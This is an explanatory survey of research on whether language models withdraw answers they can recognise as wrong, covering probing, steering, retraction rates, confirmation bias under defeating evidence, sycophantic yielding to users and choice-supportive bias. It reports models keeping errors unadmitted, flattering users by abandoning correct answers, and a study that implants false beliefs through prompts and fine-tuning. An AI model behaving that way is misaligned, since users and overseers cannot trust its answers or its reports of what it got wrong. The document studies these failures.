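# Whether AI systems revise beliefs they recognise as unjustified, and whether their reports of revision are accurate

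## What counts as a belief, an acknowledgement and a revision in a language model

A language model is a program that computes which words are likely to come next in a text. Companies build chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on these models. When a user challenges an answer, the assistant can concede that the answer had little behind it. Whether anything else changes along with the concession is a question of belief revision, which concerns how a rational agent should fit new information into what it already believes. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) summarises the classical theory of 1985: an agent keeps its beliefs logically consistent, and when new information contradicts old beliefs, it gives up the ones with the least explanatory and informational value. Theories of this kind usually assume that the agent sees every logical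 consequence of its beliefs, so it cannot give up a claim and then carelessly go on reasoning from it. Language models are not guaranteed to satisfy this assumption.

### One answer and what can happen to it

Suppose a user asks a model to name a politician who was born in New York City, and the model answers "Hillary Clinton", who was born in Chicago. (The question and the wrong answer come from *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (Yang and Jia, 2025); the rest of the exchange is made up.) The user asks what the answer is based on. The model replies that Clinton represented New York in the Senate, and that this is a poor reason to think she was born in the city. The user then asks whether the 2016 presidential election was a contest between two native New Yorkers. Donald Trump was born in Queens, so the right answer depends on where Clinton was born. Later, the user asks the 2016 question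 again in a new conversation.

The remark about the poor reason is an *acknowledgement*, a statement by the model that one of its beliefs or answers is wrong or poorly supported. If the model then takes the answer back, that is a *retraction*, whether or not it gives a better name. (Yang and Jia use the word more narrowly, for a model that admits its error unprompted and immediately after giving the answer.) A *revision* is a change in the belief itself. It shows in the model's reply to the 2016 question and in anything else it infers or does that depends on where Clinton was born.

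Any of these can happen alone. The model may call its reason poor but keep Clinton as its answer. This can be consistent, because a badly supported belief can still be true. It may replace her with Theodore Roosevelt when the user asks for another name, without saying what was wrong with the first, and still count her as a New Yorker two questions later. Or the user may paste in a biography, after which the model places Clinton's birth in Chicago in every answer but never mentions its earlier mistake. If the model apologises and withdraws its answer but later says "yes, both candidates were native New Yorkers", a reader who sees only the apology cannot tell this model from one that has revised its belief.

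The model may answer the 2016 question correctly in the first conversation but incorrectly in the second, which complicates matters further. Understanding why requires looking at where in the system a belief can appear.

### Weights, activations and context

The *weights* are the numbers in a model that training sets, often hundreds of billions of them. During training, the model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a huge body of text, and an algorithm shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. A model's *parametric knowledge* is what it can answer from its weights when asked separately, without help from the rest of a conversation. Yang and Jia tested for this with verification questions such as "Where was Hillary Clinton born?", and they kept a wrong answer for study only if the model's own replies to those questions contradicted it.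 A model can therefore wrongly answer "Hillary Clinton" to one question and still answer "Chicago" when asked where she was born, so a belief need not be stored in the weights as a single statement.

*Activations* are the numbers that a model's layers compute for each token. They depend on the weights and the text so far, and they last only as long as the computation. Researchers look in the activations for the model's *momentary belief*, which is its internal estimate, while it is generating text, of whether what it has just said is correct. Yang and Jia found that this momentary belief often differs from parametric knowledge. For example, just after the words "Hillary Clinton", the activations can resemble those that follow a correct answer, even though the model would answer "Chicago" if asked where Clinton was born.

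The *context* is the text a model is given to work from, including the developer's instructions, the user's messages, the model's own earlier replies and any *chain of thought*, the reasoning text that a model writes before its final answer. A chain of thought influences what the model writes next, as any other text in the context does. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, measured the size of this influence. They had two models write several independent chains of thought about the same question, such as how likely a certain player in a game of Werewolf was to be the werewolf, and then asked repeatedly for a probability after each one. Although each model's weights stayed the same throughout, about half of the variation in the stated probabilities was due to which chain of thought the model had been given.

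Now follow the admission through this machinery.

1. The program feeds the whole transcript to the model as tokens. The model computes activations, and from them a probability for every token in its vocabulary.
2. The program draws one token from that distribution, appends it to the transcript, and runs the model again on the longer text. The sentence "that belief was unjustified" comes about in this way, token by token.
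3. When the 2016 question arrives, the transcript contains the admission. The admission affects the activations, and through them the chances of "yes" and "no".
4. Nothing in this loop compares the output with a target or alters a weight. Only training has such a step.
5. A new conversation starts with an empty transcript and the same weights. The chance of "Hillary Clinton" is what it was the first time.

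OpenAI's developer documentation describes each text generation request as "independent and stateless", so a developer who wants a continuing conversation resends the earlier messages with each new request. If the developer leaves out a correction, the model doesn't receive it.

A correction can be carried into later conversations as text. Anthropic's *Memory tool* lets Claude write files that persist between sessions and read them back into the context later. Its chat products can also start from stored notes, which Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* invites users to inspect and edit. If the model loads a file containing "Clinton was born in Chicago", the second conversation starts with the correction in the context. To change the weights, a developer has to train the model again. *Fine-tuning* does this by running the same cycle of prediction, error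 and adjustment on a further, usually much smaller, set of examples, though it may not remove a particular belief.

*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tested whether context alone could make a model believe false claims, such as that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. For each claim, the researchers had another model write 20 system prompts (standing instructions that precede the conversation) and kept the most convincing one. The prompted model not only repeated the claim but also used it in tasks such as writing code for a smart oven, and in rough estimates only indirectly related to it, such as a bakery's maintenance budget. But it often dropped the claim when the researchers told it to answer from what it actually believed, or had a second model argue against the claim. Beliefs that the researchers had put into the weights by fine-tuning mostly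 survived the same pressure, except where they contradicted basic knowledge of the world.

In the Clinton case, any claim that the model revised its belief must therefore specify where the change occurred. A model that acknowledges its error and then reasons correctly about 2016 has revised its belief within that conversation, and this is a real change in behaviour. But its weights may not have changed at all, and later text that supports the original error may reverse the revision.

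### Four ways to measure a belief, and a weakness of each

The obvious way to find out what a model believes is to ask it. Its answers are easy to get and easy to read, and most of what is known about models' beliefs began with such answers. This method fails when two answers conflict. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) point out in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that a person's words can be compared with their actions, whereas in a plain conversation a model's words are its only actions. If a model writes that Clinton is not a New Yorker and two lines later that she is, the transcript contains no other kind of evidence to show which statement represents its belief.

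A probability gives a finer reading than a yes or no. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, distinguish several routes to one. A researcher can have the model state its confidence as a percentage, can ask the same question a hundred times and count the answers, or can read off the probability that the model assigns to the token "True" after a claim. Each has its problem. The program draws a stated percentage by lot like any other text, so on another run the model might have stated a different one. Counts depend on settings that the user chooses. The model first gives each token $k$ a score $x_k$, and the program turns the scores into probabilities by

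$$p_k = \frac{e^{x_k/T}}{\sum_i e^{x_i/T}}$$

where $T$, the temperature, is a setting outside the model. Say that "Hillary" scores one point above its only serious rival. At $T=1$ its probability is 73%, at $T=0.5$ it is 88%, at $T=2$ it is 62%, and nothing about the model has changed. Keeling and Street think that using the temperature from training, typically 1, together with undistorted sampling would deal with this, but a deeper doubt stays: the probabilities attach to tokens, and a token is not a claim about the world.

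Stated and computed probabilities can also disagree. As Hase and colleagues note, a model can express 80% confidence by giving its answer a probability of 80%, or by writing "I am 80% sure" with near certainty. Nobody knows which probability reflects the model's belief, if either does. Stated probabilities do seem to be getting more useful. For the strongest models that Smolin and Wilder tested, one stated probability predicted the model's other answers over 90% as well as an estimate drawn from all the remaining answers. It did much worse for weak models.

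Researchers can also look for beliefs in a model's activations instead of its words. They do this with a *probe*, a simple classifier trained to predict a property from those activations. Yang and Jia collected questions with equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers, ran them through the model, and trained a probe to predict whether each answer was correct from the activations just after it. They then tested the probe on answers it had not been trained on. The usual score for such a test is the *AUROC*, the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen incorrect one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation.

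A probe alone shows only that the information is present. *Steering* tests whether the model uses it. Yang and Jia computed a direction $v$ by subtracting the average activations after incorrect answers from the average after correct ones. They then replaced the activations $h$ at the end of a new answer with $h + \alpha v$ or $h - \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the size of the change, and observed what the model wrote next. If this changes whether the model retracts its answer, the direction helps cause retraction. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) sets four conditions for calling an internal state a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity (the same representation serves across different subjects), and use by the model.

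Uniformity is where probes are weakest. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained a probe for factuality on Google's open model Gemma 3, using yes/no questions, and scored how well it kept the true and false answers apart:

$$\text{margin} = \sum_i \left[\phi(q_i, a_i^+) - \phi(q_i, a_i^-)\right]$$

Here $\phi$ is the probe's score for an answer, $a_i^+$ is the factual answer to question $q_i$, and $a_i^-$ is the other answer. A negative margin means that the probe scores the other answer above the factual one. The researchers then replayed conversations to the model as if it had taken part in them. In one, an assistant discusses its own consciousness, and in another, an assistant talks at length about chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. The margin stayed roughly the same for general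 questions, such as whether sound travels through a vacuum, but became negative for questions on the conversation's own topic. A science-fiction story clearly framed as fiction had a much weaker effect.

The model's momentary beliefs may have changed, perhaps because the conversation cued it to play a role, or the direction may have stopped representing "factual" for those questions. Probe results cannot distinguish between these explanations. Steering does not easily resolve the question either, since Lampinen and colleagues found that the same intervention can have very different effects at different points in a conversation. If a probe's output flips after the model concedes its error about Clinton, that is therefore only suggestive evidence that the model revised its belief.

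Actions are the remaining evidence of what a model believes. A model that runs code, books travel or fills in forms can contradict its statements through what it does, and the smart-oven task is a modest example. But an action reveals a belief only to an observer who knows the goal. Smith and colleagues describe beliefs, desires and actions as a triad in which knowing any two lets an observer guess the third. An observer can safely guess that an animal is moved by hunger and fear, but a language model's desires are in dispute along with its beliefs, so the observer may know only its actions.

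### Why "belief" is a functional term here

In these definitions, a "belief" is a state that shapes a model's answers, inferences and actions as if some claim were true. This doesn't assume that the model has experiences. Smith and colleagues, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, similarly say that a system has a belief to the extent that one can predict its behaviour by treating it as an agent with that belief. Defining belief this way lets an experiment test whether the belief about Clinton has changed.

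The objection is that the model never had a belief to revise. On this view, it answers "Hillary Clinton" to one prompt, apologises when challenged because apologies tend to follow challenges, and answers the 2016 question with whatever tends to follow that. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, distinguishes knowing that "Burundi" is likely to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" from knowing that Burundi is to the south of Rwanda. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) goes further and argues that a model has, at most, beliefs about statistical correlations between tokens. Hase and colleagues discuss a milder version, in which a model that has learned from millions of authors may simulate whichever author the context suggests. "The model's belief about Clinton" would then have no single holder.

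Shanahan has since denied that he meant anything so sweeping. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), he argues that the word "belief" becomes more apt as systems gain senses and the ability to act. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, attributes "quasi-beliefs" to the thread of a conversation rather than to the abstract model. On that view, the second conversation about 2016 involves a different quasi-believer, one that never received the criticism, so it is not a relapse.

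The objection is surely right that if a model's answers varied with the wording of the question and followed no pattern, talk of its beliefs would explain nothing. Some weaker models are close to this. For the more capable ones, Smolin and Wilder could predict answers and decisions across differently worded prompts from a single inferred degree of belief, though they grant that a sceptic may accept every prediction and still refuse to call it belief. Such a sceptic can restate the question about revision as whether the text a model produces after an admission follows the same pattern as the text it produced before, and the experiments would be the same.

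## Whether a model that can recognise an error withdraws it

If a model answers "Hillary Clinton" when asked for someone born in a city other than Chicago, but would say she was born in Chicago if asked directly, it has the facts it needs to retract its answer. Yang and Jia measured how often models retract such answers unprompted. They used two sets of questions that models often get wrong despite having the relevant facts. The Wikidata set asks for a person with a certain profession and birthplace, such as a writer born in Oran, Algeria. The Celebrity set gives a celebrity's less famous parent and asks for the child ("Name a child of Joe Jackson"), which is harder for models than naming a celebrity's parent.

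### How often models take back answers they can refute

The researchers used wrong answers that the model's own replies to verification questions had contradicted. They also included some correct answers, to catch a model that takes back everything. They then gave the model the original question with the answer as the start of its reply, and let it continue. After "Hillary Clinton", for example, the model could stop, go on about her career, or add that she was born in Chicago and so doesn't qualify.

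They scored the results with two ratios:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{wrong answers retracted}}{\text{all wrong answers}} \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{\text{wrong answers retracted}}{\text{all answers retracted}}$$

The model fails to withdraw many of its errors when recall is low, and it also withdraws correct answers when precision is low. The three main models were open and had seven or eight billion parameters each.

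| Model | Wikidata recall | Wikidata precision | Celebrity recall | Celebrity precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.8% | 90.1% | 14.8% | 77.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 11.2% | 88.2% | 2.9% | 96.7% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 13.2% | 98.8% | 1.5% | 88.2% |

Llama did best, but it retracted only about a quarter of its wrong Wikidata answers. OLMo retracted 15 of its 1,000 wrong Celebrity answers. The answers that the models did retract were usually wrong. But the precision of Qwen and OLMo on Celebrity is less impressive than it looks, because over 80% of their test answers were wrong. OLMo would have scored about 83% by retracting at random.

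A larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, judged which replies counted as retractions and agreed with a human check on 77 of 80 examples. Its standard was lenient. In one example from its instructions, a reply names Guus Hiddink as a football manager born in Sydney and adds that he was born in Melbourne, which is near Sydney. This counts as a retraction because the added fact conflicts with the question, although the reply never withdraws Hiddink's name. Other grading schemes are stricter. The rubric in *Features as Rewards* (2026) gives a poor mark to a retraction that acknowledges the error and then repeats the claim. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) records separately whether a model admits a mistake, whether it backtracks and whether it reaches the right answer. Under rules like these, the recall figures in the table would probably be lower still.

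The share of wrong answers a model retracts also depends heavily on how the user phrases the question. Llama retracted 26% of its wrong answers to questions like "Name an association football player who was born in Naples, Italy". It retracted 46% when the questions began with "Can you name" and 6% when they ended with "Just name one".

### Whether the model believes its error or keeps silent about it

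A model may fail to retract a wrong answer because, just after answering, it momentarily believes the answer is correct. Or it may register the error at that moment but not say so. In the first case, it has no error to report until its internal estimate of whether the answer is correct improves. In the second, it needs training to report the errors it registers.

Yang and Jia trained their probe on 2,400 answers to general-knowledge questions unrelated to retraction, with the incorrect answers written by GPT-4 Turbo. They then applied the probe to the activations just after the models' own Wikidata and Celebrity answers. It was poor at separating right answers from wrong ones, but much better at predicting which answers a model would go on to retract. It gave most of the unretracted errors scores similar to those of correct answers. If the models had recognised their errors but not retracted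 them, the probe should have given low scores to wrong answers in general, whether or not the models retracted them.

Ordinary uncertainty does not explain the pattern. For Llama, two measures of uncertainty predicted retraction barely better than guessing: how widely the model's probabilities were spread over different tokens as it wrote an answer (AUROC 0.52), and how often it gave the same answer in five attempts (AUROC 0.53).

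Steering experiments showed that this internal estimate helps cause retraction. Steering towards "incorrect" made the models retract over 70% of the time, and steering towards "correct" cut retraction to nearly zero. The effect depended little on whether the answer was true. When steered towards "incorrect", Llama retracted 93% of its wrong Wikidata answers, but its precision fell to 52%, which implies that it also retracted about 87% of its correct ones.

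The same direction had some effect on arithmetic word problems. In one, Carla is downloading a 200 GB file when her computer restarts at 40%, and she has to begin again from zero. Without steering, Llama calculated the time for the remaining 60%. When the researchers steered it towards "incorrect" at the 60% figure, it wrote "60%", then added that Carla has to start again and download all 200 GB. Steering towards "incorrect" led to the right final answer in 38% of 188 problems that Llama had got wrong. But steering towards "correct" did so in 18%, so part of the improvement probably came from disturbing the calculation, regardless of the direction.

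One of the study's results complicates the conclusion that the models believed their errors. For a later experiment, Yang and Jia trained another probe on Llama's own right and wrong answers, and it told them apart with 82% accuracy. So the activations after an answer seem to contain some sign of whether it is correct, and the probe trained on general-knowledge questions missed much of it. The new probe may have detected something other than truth, because the researchers supplemented Llama's correct answers with ones from the reference data, which may differ from answers the model would produce itself. Still, when they steered Llama along the direction separating right from wrong Wikidata answers, it retracted 79% of its errors, so the model can respond to a signal of this kind.

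The evidence favours the view that the model believes its error, if "belief" means the estimate that governs what the model writes next. It does not rule out a sign of the error in the same activations that is too weak to affect the reply. If there is such a sign, the model would need a stronger signal rather than new information to retract the error, though this is not quite the same as knowing it is wrong and keeping silent.

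### How the estimate affects the reply

Part of the effect comes from whether the model stops writing. Models steered towards "correct" more often ended the reply straight after the name, while models steered towards "incorrect" tended to continue with a birthplace or a profession. Writing a detail such as "born in Chicago" puts the contradiction into the model's own context. This also fits the low recall for questions ending in "Just name one", which prompts the model to stop there.

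To test whether stopping was the whole explanation, Yang and Jia added the word "is" after each answer, so that the model had to continue from, for example, "Hillary Clinton is". This alone raised Llama's recall on Wikidata from 26% to 57%. It made almost no difference on Celebrity, perhaps because a sentence that begins this way is more likely to give the person's profession than their parents. Steering still had a large effect with "is" added, and steering towards "incorrect" raised recall to 97% on Wikidata and 82% on Celebrity.

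The rest of the effect involves *attention*, the part of a language model that brings information from earlier tokens into the computation for the next one. Each earlier token supplies a vector of information, called its *value*, and an attention weight sets how much that vector counts. Steering towards "incorrect" increased the attention weights on the answer and also changed its value vectors. To separate these changes, the researchers used *patching*, which meant copying one component from a steered run into an unsteered run and measuring how much of the effect this reproduced.

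With "is" in place, copying the attention weights raised Llama's recall on Wikidata from 57% to only 59%, while copying the value vectors raised it to 98%, as much as full steering did. On Celebrity, the value vectors accounted for a good part of the effect but not all of it. Too little attention to the answer therefore does not explain the models' failure to retract, because more attention to "Hillary Clinton" does little if the information stored at that position still marks the answer as correct.

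The researchers changed that information by fine-tuning each model on examples in which "is the correct answer" followed right answers and "is not the correct answer" followed wrong ones. Llama's recall rose from 26% to 85% on Wikidata and from 15% to 90% on Celebrity. Its precision rose from 77% to 90% on Celebrity but fell from 90% to 78% on Wikidata, where the model also rejected more correct answers.

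Two results suggest that training changed the estimate behind these phrases, rather than only teaching the model to add them. After training, the original probe was better at separating right answers from wrong ones, so the model's momentary beliefs now agreed more closely with its parametric knowledge. The original steering direction also still worked, and steering towards "correct" cut Llama's recall on Wikidata from 85% to 28%. However, the researchers trained and tested each model on the same kind of question, and the training format required a verdict after every answer. The results therefore don't establish whether a model trained this way would catch an error in, for example, a medical summary.

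Yang and Jia also got this improvement without retraining the model. They used the probe trained on Llama's own answers to decide whether to steer each new answer towards "correct" or "incorrect". Recall on Wikidata rose to 74%, with 81% precision.

### Calling evidence damaging and keeping the conclusion

In these experiments, nobody asked the model to assess its answer before it continued. In ordinary use, someone may ask what an answer is based on, and the model may concede that its reason was poor but keep the answer. A study of *defeasible reasoning*, in which a conclusion holds until new information gives reason to withdraw it, comes closer to that case. If heavy blocks are normally on the table and Block A is heavy, it is reasonable to conclude that Block A is on the table. Learning that Block A is an exception to the rule removes the reason for that conclusion.

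In *DERELAB*, Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026) generated 900 conversations that call for this kind of reasoning, using invented names such as "Kitylu" so that models could not answer from memory. A third of the conversations concerned default rules like the one about blocks. After each new fact, the researchers asked the model whether the information supported the hypothesis ("yes", "no" or "unknown"), and then whether the update had strengthened the hypothesis, weakened it or had no effect. The model had to answer with only the required word. An algorithm worked out the correct answers from the rules and facts given so far.

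The researchers then selected the turns in which the model's previous answer had been "yes", and calculated

$$\text{gap} = \text{accuracy after supporting updates} - \text{accuracy after defeating updates}$$

where accuracy refers to the "yes", "no" or "unknown" answer. A large gap means that the model handles evidence for its current answer much better than evidence against it, which Sadhu and colleagues interpret as confirmation bias. The last column shows how often the model correctly labelled a defeating update as weakening the hypothesis.

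| Model | Correct after supporting update | Correct after defeating update | Gap | Correctly labelled "weaken" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 97.0% | 3.5% | 0.935 | 64.3% |
| Qwen3 32B | 97.6% | 30.7% | 0.670 | 80.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 87.1% | 20.3% | 0.668 | 95.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 69.7% | 14.9% | 0.548 | 85.1% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 99.4% | 90.7% | 0.088 | 97.0% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 95.0% | 86.8% | 0.082 | 88.7% |

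The models differ greatly, and size does not explain the difference. Google's Gemma 4 12B, with 12 billion weights, usually revised its answer when it should have, while OpenAI's GPT-5.1 almost never did. Qwen3 32B's gap was only 0.008 in the mode where it reasons at length before answering.

The last column makes the result relevant to admissions of error. GPT-5 mini labelled the update as weakening in 95% of these turns but gave the correct new verdict in only 20%, so it must have recognised the weakening and still given the wrong verdict in at least 75% of them. The same calculation gives at least 70% for Llama 3.1 70B and at least 60% for GPT-5.1. Sadhu and colleagues call this pattern "know-but-don't-output" and conclude that the models understand the evidence but fail to revise their beliefs.

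But an update can weaken a conclusion without overturning it. If a forecast changes from a 90% chance of rain to 70%, the case for rain is weaker, but rain is still more likely than not. A model that read the questions this way could consistently answer "weaken" and "yes". In the benchmark this combination is a mistake, because a defeating update changes the verdict, but the models were not given that rule. The instructions for default rules don't define "no", whereas those for another part of the benchmark, on properties that a category passes down to its members, tell the model to answer "no" if something explicitly blocks the inheritance.

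GPT-5 mini was correct after 99.7% of defeating updates and GPT-5.1 after 71% when "no" was defined. This would be expected if the undefined "no" had caused many of their failures, but it doesn't prove that, because the inheritance problems were also simpler in structure and did not include the question about strengthening and weakening. Some other models, including the two Gemma models in the table, did worse on the inheritance problems. Gemma 4 31B was correct after 91% of defeating updates under the vaguer instructions, so it was possible for a model to find the intended answer without the definition.

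A model that moves from "yes" to "unknown" when the algorithm expects "no" has stopped affirming the conclusion, but the accuracy score treats it like a model that kept saying "yes". Sadhu and colleagues also counted how often a model's last answer about a hypothesis matched its first when the correct answer had changed in between. This happened in 43% of cases for GPT-5.1, 48% for Qwen3 32B and 2% for GPT-5 mini. The 2% figure is hard to reconcile with GPT-5 mini keeping "yes" after four in five defeating updates, so it probably either moved to "unknown" or revised its answer a few turns late. GPT-5.1 and Qwen3 32B are therefore better examples of models that keep a conclusion after judging that the evidence counts against it, even though GPT-5 mini shows the widest split.

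The claim that the models know the effect of an update is also weaker than it first appears. In the standard order, a model gave its verdict before labelling the update, so after answering "no" it might have chosen "weaken" just to be consistent. The researchers reran six models with the questions reversed. Gemma 4 31B labelled 26% of the defeating updates correctly, down from 97%, and Qwen3 32B fell from 80% to 41%. The gap between supporting and defeating evidence stayed about the same or grew, reaching 0.816 for Qwen3 32B. The failure to revise therefore persisted when the order changed, but correct labelling often depended on the model considering the verdict first. GPT-5 mini, GPT-5.1 and Llama 3.1 70B were not among the six, and the reversed order might affect them differently.

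### Larger models and different training

Yang and Jia's main results come from small models answering short factual questions. They repeated the Wikidata test on Llama 3.1 70B, which retracted 53% of its wrong answers with 91% precision. The 8B version retracted half that share of its wrong answers. The probe again predicted retraction better than correctness, though less well than in the smaller models.

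They excluded models trained to reason at length, which often write things like "Wait, no, that's not right" before they settle on an answer and so may behave quite differently. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) gives some evidence of this. Researchers planted errors in the reasoning of models with between 7 billion and 671 billion weights and let them continue. All of the models corrected some of the errors, but success rates fell by an average of 78 percentage points in models below 30 billion weights and 42 points in larger ones, excluding the reasoning model R1, the only model whose performance held up. However, a model can recover from a planted error without admitting it, and some of the corrections were only implicit.

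Training can also change how often a model admits failure without making it any better or worse at the task. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, trained a small Qwen model on a puzzle in which it must combine four numbers to reach a target. The model had already learned to report failed attempts, but this further training rewarded only correct solutions. Across 20 runs that differed only in their random seed, the resulting models solved 34% to 49% of the puzzles and admitted 26% to 90% of their failures. When the researchers kept the seed fixed and changed only how the computer divided up the calculations, which affects rounding, admission rates still ranged from 19% to 85%.

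Feng and colleagues also looked for the point in a reply where models failed to admit errors. The models nearly always reached a place where a report of failure could begin, but differed in whether they wrote one. Inserting the paragraph break that usually came before such a report made admissions more frequent and more consistent. Adding a message that a checker had found the attempt incorrect did not make them more consistent. As with the added "is", a small change in the text can lead to an admission, in this case without further evidence of the error. The researchers caution that this does not show whether a model that did not report its failure had recognised it.

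Admission rates also varied in a larger model, a Qwen model with 32 billion weights that the researchers instructed to report its failures. Across eight training runs, the rate ranged from 6% to 63% by their stricter measure, although the model's success at the puzzle varied widely too. An admission rate measured on one trained model may therefore not hold for another trained the same way.

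## How models change their answers under criticism, new evidence and long contexts

The models in the previous section mostly kept answers they had reason to drop. Models also sometimes give up correct answers too easily. When a user doubts a correct answer without giving a reason, the model apologises and replaces it with a wrong one. The apology reads the same whether or not the user had a point, so judging whether the change was justified requires looking at the user's message.

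### Disagreement and evidence

The message "I don't think that's right, are you sure?" tells a model only that the user disagrees. A pasted encyclopedia entry tells it something about the question. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, define two kinds of changed answer on this basis. *Unsupported yielding* occurs when a model answers correctly, meets an objection that contains no new information, and moves to a wrong answer. *Rational updating* occurs when a model answers wrongly, receives relevant evidence, and moves to the right answer. The corresponding rates are

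$$R_{\text{yield}} = \frac{\text{correct answers abandoned under pressure}}{\text{all correct first answers}} \qquad R_{\text{update}} = \frac{\text{wrong answers corrected after evidence}}{\text{all wrong first answers}}$$

A good model has a low yielding rate and a high updating rate. Earlier work usually calls yielding *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to side with its user even when this makes its answers less accurate.

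The researchers tested four small open models on common misconceptions, little-known facts, true-or-false claims and algebra problems. To apply pressure, they wrote "I think the answer is", followed by a wrong answer and "Are you sure?" To supply evidence, they gave the model a short note that supported the right answer. They presented the note either as a reference or, after the words "I think", as the user's own opinion. These are the averages over the four sets of questions:

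| Model | Yielded to pressure | Updated after reference note | Updated after same note as user's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.5% | 60.7% | 53.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 73.6% | 64.1% | 55.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.9% | 59.8% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 17.1% | 53.7% | 40.0% |

Both Llama models gave up correct answers under pressure more often than they corrected wrong ones after reading the evidence. But all four models updated less when the note was presented as the user's opinion, which is hard to explain if they were only trying to please the user.

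Neither rate measures only what it is defined to measure. The pressure message names an alternative answer, and the user's opinion counts as weak evidence for it, especially when the fact is little known. The notes always support the right answer, so a model that accepted every note without weighing it would get a perfect updating score. A wrong answer to a true-or-false question can only change to the right one. Llama 3.1 abandoned 91% of its correct true-or-false answers under pressure and corrected 80% of its wrong ones after a reference note, but some of those corrections may just come from a habit of switching whenever the user writes again.

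The definitions also leave out the Clinton example, in which the first answer is wrong and a bare "are you sure?" might be enough to make the model correct it. The model's parametric knowledge would support that change, even though the user gave no evidence for it.

### What training against yielding does to updating

Ma and colleagues used direct preference optimisation, a form of fine-tuning that makes the better of two replies more likely, to reduce yielding. They used three sets of training examples: one for keeping correct answers under pressure, one for correcting wrong answers when given evidence, and one that combined the two.

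Training against pressure did the most harm to Llama 3.1 on the true-or-false claims. It lowered the model's yielding rate by 32.9 percentage points, but it also lowered the updating rate by 53.7 points for reference notes and 48.9 points for the user's opinion. On the algebra problems, training on evidence raised updating after a reference note by 15.0 points, but it also raised yielding by 11.7 points.

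Training against pressure reduced yielding in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and question set, but in nine of those 12 at least one of the two updating rates also fell. In the other four, all involving Qwen3, yielding increased. The combined training still improved some of the rates at the expense of others in seven of the 16.

The trade-off was less regular than it looks from the count of nine out of 12, which includes falls as small as 1.2 points. The test on misconceptions had only 120 questions, so Llama 3.1's 3-point fall amounts to about two answers. On little-known facts, the same training made Llama 3.1 yield 41.9 points less and update about 10 points more, so the two goals do not always conflict. The 53.7-point fall was on true-or-false questions, and part of it may be a drop in the indiscriminate switching that the training was meant to remove.

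The researchers then looked inside the models for a cause. They ranked individual neurons by how much each one's response to the user's message shifted the balance between the right and the wrong answer. Depending on the model and the questions, 38% to 90% of the top 50 neurons for yielding were also in the top 50 for updating. Chance would produce an overlap below 0.03%. They also computed a steering direction for each behaviour,

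$$v = \mathbb{E}\left[h(\text{question, message}) - h(\text{question alone})\right]$$

where $h$ stands for the activations at the answer. The two directions had an average cosine similarity of between 0.40 and 0.84, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated ones. But both directions take a run with no second message as their starting point, so each includes whatever the model does on receiving any reply at all. Some of the similarity might appear even if the message were about the weather.

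Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2024) found a similar trade-off earlier, in *Belief Revision*. Among the roughly 30 models they tested, those that were good at revising conclusions often did worse when new information called for no revision. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) proposes an explanation, treating deference to the user as one case of a generally useful process in which models revise answers using whatever they read in a conversation. Problems arise when models give a user's assertion more weight than its evidence deserves. In the paper's experiments, models also revised their answers in response to external sources, more so when the information was better supported, and they still deferred when there was no user approval to gain. If this account is right, developers need to make models more selective about which information changes their answers, which is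 harder than making them revise less. Ma and colleagues' results improved only modestly when they removed the part that the two steering directions shared. On the misconception questions, ten of 36 steering settings then improved both updating rates without increasing yielding, compared with five before.

### The effect of seeing its own answer

When a model receives criticism, its earlier answer is usually still in its context. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of having that answer in context from the effect of the criticism. Their main experiment used Google's Gemma 3 12B.

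1. The model chose between two options, such as 16.8 and 25.3 for the latitude of Ban Pa Sak. The researchers computed its confidence from the scores it gave to "a" and "b", using a temperature that brought stated confidence close to actual accuracy.
2. A new prompt repeated the question, with the model's first answer either shown or replaced by "xx". A model that saw "xx" had no memory of its choice, a condition that nobody can create in a human volunteer.
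3. The prompt added that another language model, with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%, had given the same answer or the opposite one. In a neutral version, "xx" replaced the adviser's answer as well. The adviser did not exist.
4. The model gave its final answer, and the researchers computed its confidence again.

Averaged over all kinds of advice, the final answer differed from the first in 32.5% of cases when the first answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was shown. When the adviser disagreed, the figures were 85.0% and 39.2%. With the first answer hidden, a "change of mind" means only that two separate attempts gave different answers. With the answer shown and no advice, Gemma never changed it. Seeing the answer also raised the model's confidence in it by about 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, although the answer contained no new information about the city. The researchers call this a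 *choice-supportive bias*, after people's tendency to think better of an option because they chose it.

To test whether the model was simply copying the answer it saw, the researchers asked it which of two numbers was even and sometimes showed it a wrong answer as its own. It changed 74.5% of those answers, compared with 8.8% when the answer shown was its real one, so its final answer still depended on the question. The bias towards its first answer also persisted when the prompt contained all the facts needed, which rules out a general preference for text in the context over knowledge in the weights. But the bias depended on the label "your answer". It disappeared when the prompt attributed the first answer to another language model, and the final answer then differed from the first about as often when the first was visible (33.2%) as when it was hidden (31.3%).

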